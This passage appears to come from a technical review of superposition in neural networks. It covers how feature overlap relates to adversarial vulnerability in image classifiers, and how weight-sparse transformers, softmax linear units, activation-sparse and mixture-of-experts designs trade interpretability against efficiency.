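The capacity formula from the small autoencoder gives the size of the effect. Suppose someone can change all the input features, but the squares of the changes must add up to 1. Spending the whole budget on feature i raises its linear readout by 1, if its direction has length one. Spreading the budget over all features in proportion to their overlap with i raises it by

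√(Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²) = 1/√C_i

where C_i is the capacity of feature i. With no overlap, this is 1. For an opposite pair it is 1.41, and for evenly spread directions it is √(d/m), the square root of the number of features per dimension. A million features in 4,096 dimensions would give 15.6. The calculation ignores the ReLU and assumes that small changes to the input can move every feature independently, so it does not predict how vulnerable a real network is.

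In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their autoencoders became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as superposition appeared, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition could explain.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the connection in both directions. They first varied the sparsity of features in autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then used adversarial training, which trains networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, and found that it reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In their example, the average overlap in the ordinary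 network was about twice that in the robust one.

The robust networks were often less vulnerable than ordinary ones with the same number of features per dimension, so the amount of superposition explained only part of the difference in vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

They then studied ResNet18, an image classifier whose true features are unknown. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately with the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

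In the last stage of the ordinary ResNet18, an average of 126 latents were active on normal images and 351 on images altered by a strong attack, which fits the idea that attacks move many features at once. A weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128, so if it also fooled the network, it did so without activating many more latents. Unusual images might activate extra latents for other reasons, and a comparison with random changes of the same size would help rule this out.

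### Attacks that follow the overlaps between classes

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap between features directly. Their small networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions and chose the class with the most evidence. The researchers could recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they knew whether the network was mistaken or the input now belonged to another class.

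When the networks had fewer dimensions than classes, an automatic search found attacks that closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence because the main networks were linear, and the best attack on a linear network follows directly from its weights. Stronger evidence is that when every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

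The experiments may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes so that their evidence occurred together raised the share to 33%. When the evidence co-occurred in a circular pattern, like that of the months, the networks arranged their directions almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

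The researchers then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the results for a dataset with ten classes.

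| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes (absolute cosine) | Correlation between predicted and actual effects on other classes | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best where the layer is narrowest, partly because of geometry. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on a position in a plane, so moving from one class to another must change the others in a regular way. The correlation describes which classes an attack affects, not how easily it succeeds. The network with ten dimensions was also vulnerable to attack, although its classes barely overlapped and the overlaps predicted little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

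Classes can overlap even in a network without a narrow layer. When the researchers removed that layer and increased weight decay, the activations varied mainly along 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Most of this overlap is between related features rather than accidental. Networks trained from different starting points developed similar overlaps, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. Gorton and Lewis, by contrast, suppose that adversarial changes look like noise because they act on many unrelated features. Tests on the class directions of an output layer provide little evidence about that idea, because it concerns the much larger number of features in earlier layers.

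### Rival explanations of adversarial vulnerability

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that many small changes to an input can add up even in a linear model. This can happen without any overlap between features. Suppose a feature's readout gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image a weight of size 1/√3,072. Changing every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the readout increases it by 0.43, about 55 times the typical effect of random changes of that size. Stevinson and colleagues accept that this accumulation makes attacks possible, but argue that overlap determines which directions are sensitive.

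Another explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that tiny changes to an image can destroy. Their best evidence came from training a network on attacked images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for. The network still learned to classify normal images correctly, so the attacks must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference would have the same effect, because an attack that exploits interference activates parts of the circuits that the network uses for real objects.

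The disagreement affects how to interpret adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis think the trained networks are more robust partly because their features overlap less. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training first removes fragile features, and the remaining ones then overlap less because there are fewer of them. In its experiments, adversarially trained networks did drop more features, and the dropped features had more interference than those that remained. The remaining features tended to form opposite pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis had seen vulnerability dip.

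The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a feature can be fragile because of its overlaps, and would be robust if its direction were at right angles to those that determine the class. Telling the explanations apart in a large classifier would require changing the overlap while keeping the same features, which Gorton and Lewis could not do in ResNet18. If overlap is a main cause, they expect that making a network more robust without making it larger would unavoidably reduce the number of features it can represent.

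## Transformers trained with few connections

If Gorton and Lewis are right, keeping features apart has a downside. One way to measure it is to train a network under a rule that discourages features from sharing, then compare that network with an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers whose weights are mostly zero.

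### Why few connections discourage superposition

The models are small transformers that predict Python code, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They restricted activations less severely, allowing at most a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point.

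An ordinary transformer can store a feature along any direction of the residual stream without needing extra weights. When weights are scarce, the directions that need the fewest are the stream's own axes, or channels. Writing a feature to one channel takes one weight, and each later neuron that reads it needs one more. Spreading the feature over ten channels takes ten weights to write it and ten more for each neuron that reads it. If five neurons read the feature, the total is 6 weights with one channel and 60 with ten.

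Two features could still share a channel, but sharing saves no weights, and a neuron that needs only one of the features then needs extra connections to cancel the other. The researchers could also add spare channels by widening the stream while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, whereas doubling the width of an ordinary network quadruples the number of weights in a matrix.

Few connections also prevent most of the leaks that Turner and colleagues found in their one-layer model. If every neuron writes to four of the 2,048 channels and every later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random, only about 0.8% of pairs share a channel. The direct virtual weight is exactly zero for all other pairs and needs no pruning after training. Leo Gao wrote in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that this is a straightforward way to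 rule out interference weights, though at "a terrible cost" in training. The approach works only if one treats the neurons and channels themselves as the features.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In their circuits, the nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and reads from or writes to single residual channels, and the edges are nonzero weights. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. To find it, they trained an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training text.

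Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the nodes in a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task.

One of the simplest circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. The string opens with a bracket followed by a double or a single quote. The first layer of neurons writes two signals at this token. One channel is positive for both kinds of quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
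2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second as its value, which determines what it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the position with the largest key, the opening quote.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

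The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even these parts are also used for other computations. The quote-type channel also stores two properties with opposite signs, like an opposite pair in the small autoencoder. This overlap is harmless because a string cannot open with both kinds of quote.

This example is much simpler than most. Average circuits in the researchers' scaling experiments had hundreds or thousands of edges. The researchers chose this one partly because it seemed simple, and they spent about a day on it.

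Another circuit detects whether a list is nested. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If so, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the signal until the model treats a nested list as flat. Both predictions were correct, and the second also held for the model before pruning. This is evidence at the highest of Shi and colleagues' six levels, because the account had not been fitted to the behaviour it predicted.

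### Whether the circuits belong to the model

Pruning can also find circuits for tasks that a model does not perform. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. That circuit had about 30 nodes and chose the "right" word more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

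In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned with sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second person, and many did. The full model must have used a different rule, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, and thinks using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Both models were pruned the same way, so the 16-fold difference may remain with a stricter method. Drori lists testing this as a next step.

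*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights without relying on pruned circuits. It sets one weight to zero, records where the predictions change most, has a language model write a short program to identify those places, and then tests the program on new text. By the strictest criterion, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% for a sparse model trained on stories and 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, although most still fail the test.

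### Circuit size and overlap

Gao and colleagues did not measure the overlap between feature directions. If the channels are taken as the directions, the overlap is zero because the axes are at right angles, but a channel could still have more than one meaning. Some nodes had a single meaning even across the whole training distribution, while others did not. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions, though much less than in dense models.

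The researchers measured the kurtosis of the residual stream, the fourth-moment quantity in the model of Scherlis and colleagues. It rose as the weights became sparser, which means that channels were more often near zero and occasionally far from it. This is consistent with each channel holding one rare feature, but also with several rarer features sharing a channel. By the earlier formula, a feature active on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 180, and a channel shared by ten independent features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, has a kurtosis of about 183.

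The experiments show that computations became simpler and more local, which is only indirect evidence of less superposition.

### What sparse weights cost

At a fixed total size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on ordinary code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. A wider model then has fewer connections per neuron and more possible positions for them. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight's position carries about 11 bits of information in addition to its value.

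The main scaling experiments covered models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion parameters in total. Gao and colleagues have so far found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip has specialized circuits that can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but it can do only about 60 trillion without them. Scattered weights cannot use these circuits efficiently, which alone could account for a factor of about 16. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better software and training could reduce the inefficiency, but the researchers expect irregular sparsity always to be less efficient than dense computation.

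For this reason, they suggest using sparse models to study dense ones rather than training frontier models this way. They trained "bridges" that translate activations between sparse and dense models. In one test, they changed the quote-type channel of a sparse model and translated the change into a dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect.

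### The softmax linear unit

An earlier attempt at Anthropic changed only the function that each layer applies to its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should push features onto single neurons.

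In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, removed this loss in performance and kept the gain in interpretability.

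The normalisation may also have brought superposition back. Multiplying all its inputs by the same number leaves its output unchanged, so a spread-out feature that the softmax has shrunk can return to full size. The denominator of the softmax therefore cancels out, and later layers receive what they would have received from the simpler function x·eˣ. That function still amplifies large activations relative to small ones, but neurons suppress one another only in the activations that researchers inspect.

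Elhage and colleagues also found experimental signs that some features had become harder to see, stored in small activations across many neurons, which they considered moderate evidence for superposition. But they had added the normalisation to make training work better, so part of the recovered performance may have nothing to do with hidden features. Barez and colleagues conclude that training still favours compression under a local constraint, which is a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight sparsity does.

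### Newer designs and their costs

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to have much smaller drawbacks than limiting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories, keeping only the eight strongest activations among the 8,192 neurons in each layer. A language model then described 100 neurons and used each description to distinguish texts that activate the neuron from texts that do not.

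| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The models in the first and last rows have the same loss, so the more interpretable neurons took eight times as many neurons per layer. Across 35 models, the loss was approximately

loss ≈ 1.70 · r^(−0.038) · a^(−0.015)

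where r is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and a is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting a from 64 to 8 requires only 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant.

This design separates neurons but not directions in the residual stream. All 8,192 neurons in a layer write to the same 256 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. If the vectors were random and equally strong, eight active neurons would typically add interference of √(8/256) ≈ 0.18 to a readout.

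Because the output vectors are known, dictionaries can also be tested against them directly. Korznikov and colleagues gave a sparse autoencoder the correct numbers of total and active latents. The latent closest to each true vector had an average cosine of 0.47 with it, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder and about 0.24 for the closest of an equal number of random directions. This is one argument for building networks with separate features instead of trying to separate the features later.

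Mixture-of-experts models may separate features somewhat, although developers adopted them for efficiency. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well small groups of neurons detect 58 concepts in 12 language models. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, especially when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all of its 7 billion.

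However, this comparison favours the experts, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router had sent to each expert and then chose the best expert in any layer. Sorting the tokens can itself make neurons look selective, as inneratom-ai found. A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with named concepts built in. Just before the output, a module rewrites the activations as a sum of vectors for labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The labels come from a library of over 33,000 concepts. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the penalty from adding the module did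 not grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. But a separate vector does not give a concept a separate dimension. When they subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, so they had to add a ReLU to ensure that the subtraction could only lower scores. Features in earlier layers can also still overlap.

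Attention connections seem easier to remove. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduced them to about 0.4% of their original number in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without raising the loss. These connections link positions in the text, so removing them does not separate the features stored at each position.

### A price of efficiency or a product of design

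If superposition is necessary for efficiency, separating features should always require a larger network or lead to a higher loss. The results for the softmax linear unit without normalisation and the weight-sparse models fit this prediction. So does another experiment, in which Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. But the dense layer had to copy a computation already divided among thousands of specialised neurons. If it had learned the task directly, it might have merged related features into broader ones, as Cammarata reports for small vision networks.

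The opposite view is that superposition follows mostly from the architecture. Mixture-of-experts models and Cammarata's retrained vision networks support this view, since better or more efficient designs seem to have cleaner neurons. But this evidence is about neurons, not directions in the residual stream.

Separating features in the residual stream takes far more resources than separating them in neurons. A fixed set of directions overlaps less in a wider model, but giving each of a million features its own dimension would require a stream 244 times as wide as one with 4,096 dimensions. Dense matrices between such streams would be about 60,000 times as large. Keeping nearly all of those weights at zero avoids most of the extra parameters, but such a network runs inefficiently on current hardware. Present evidence suggests that changes to architecture can remove much of the mixing in neurons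 with a moderate loss of efficiency, while overlap in the stream seems harder to avoid in an efficient model.

Some nodes in OpenAI's sparse models are still shared by several features. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful even when a model has few nonzero weights, or that their models are too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. If narrowness is the cause, the sharing should disappear as the models become wider.
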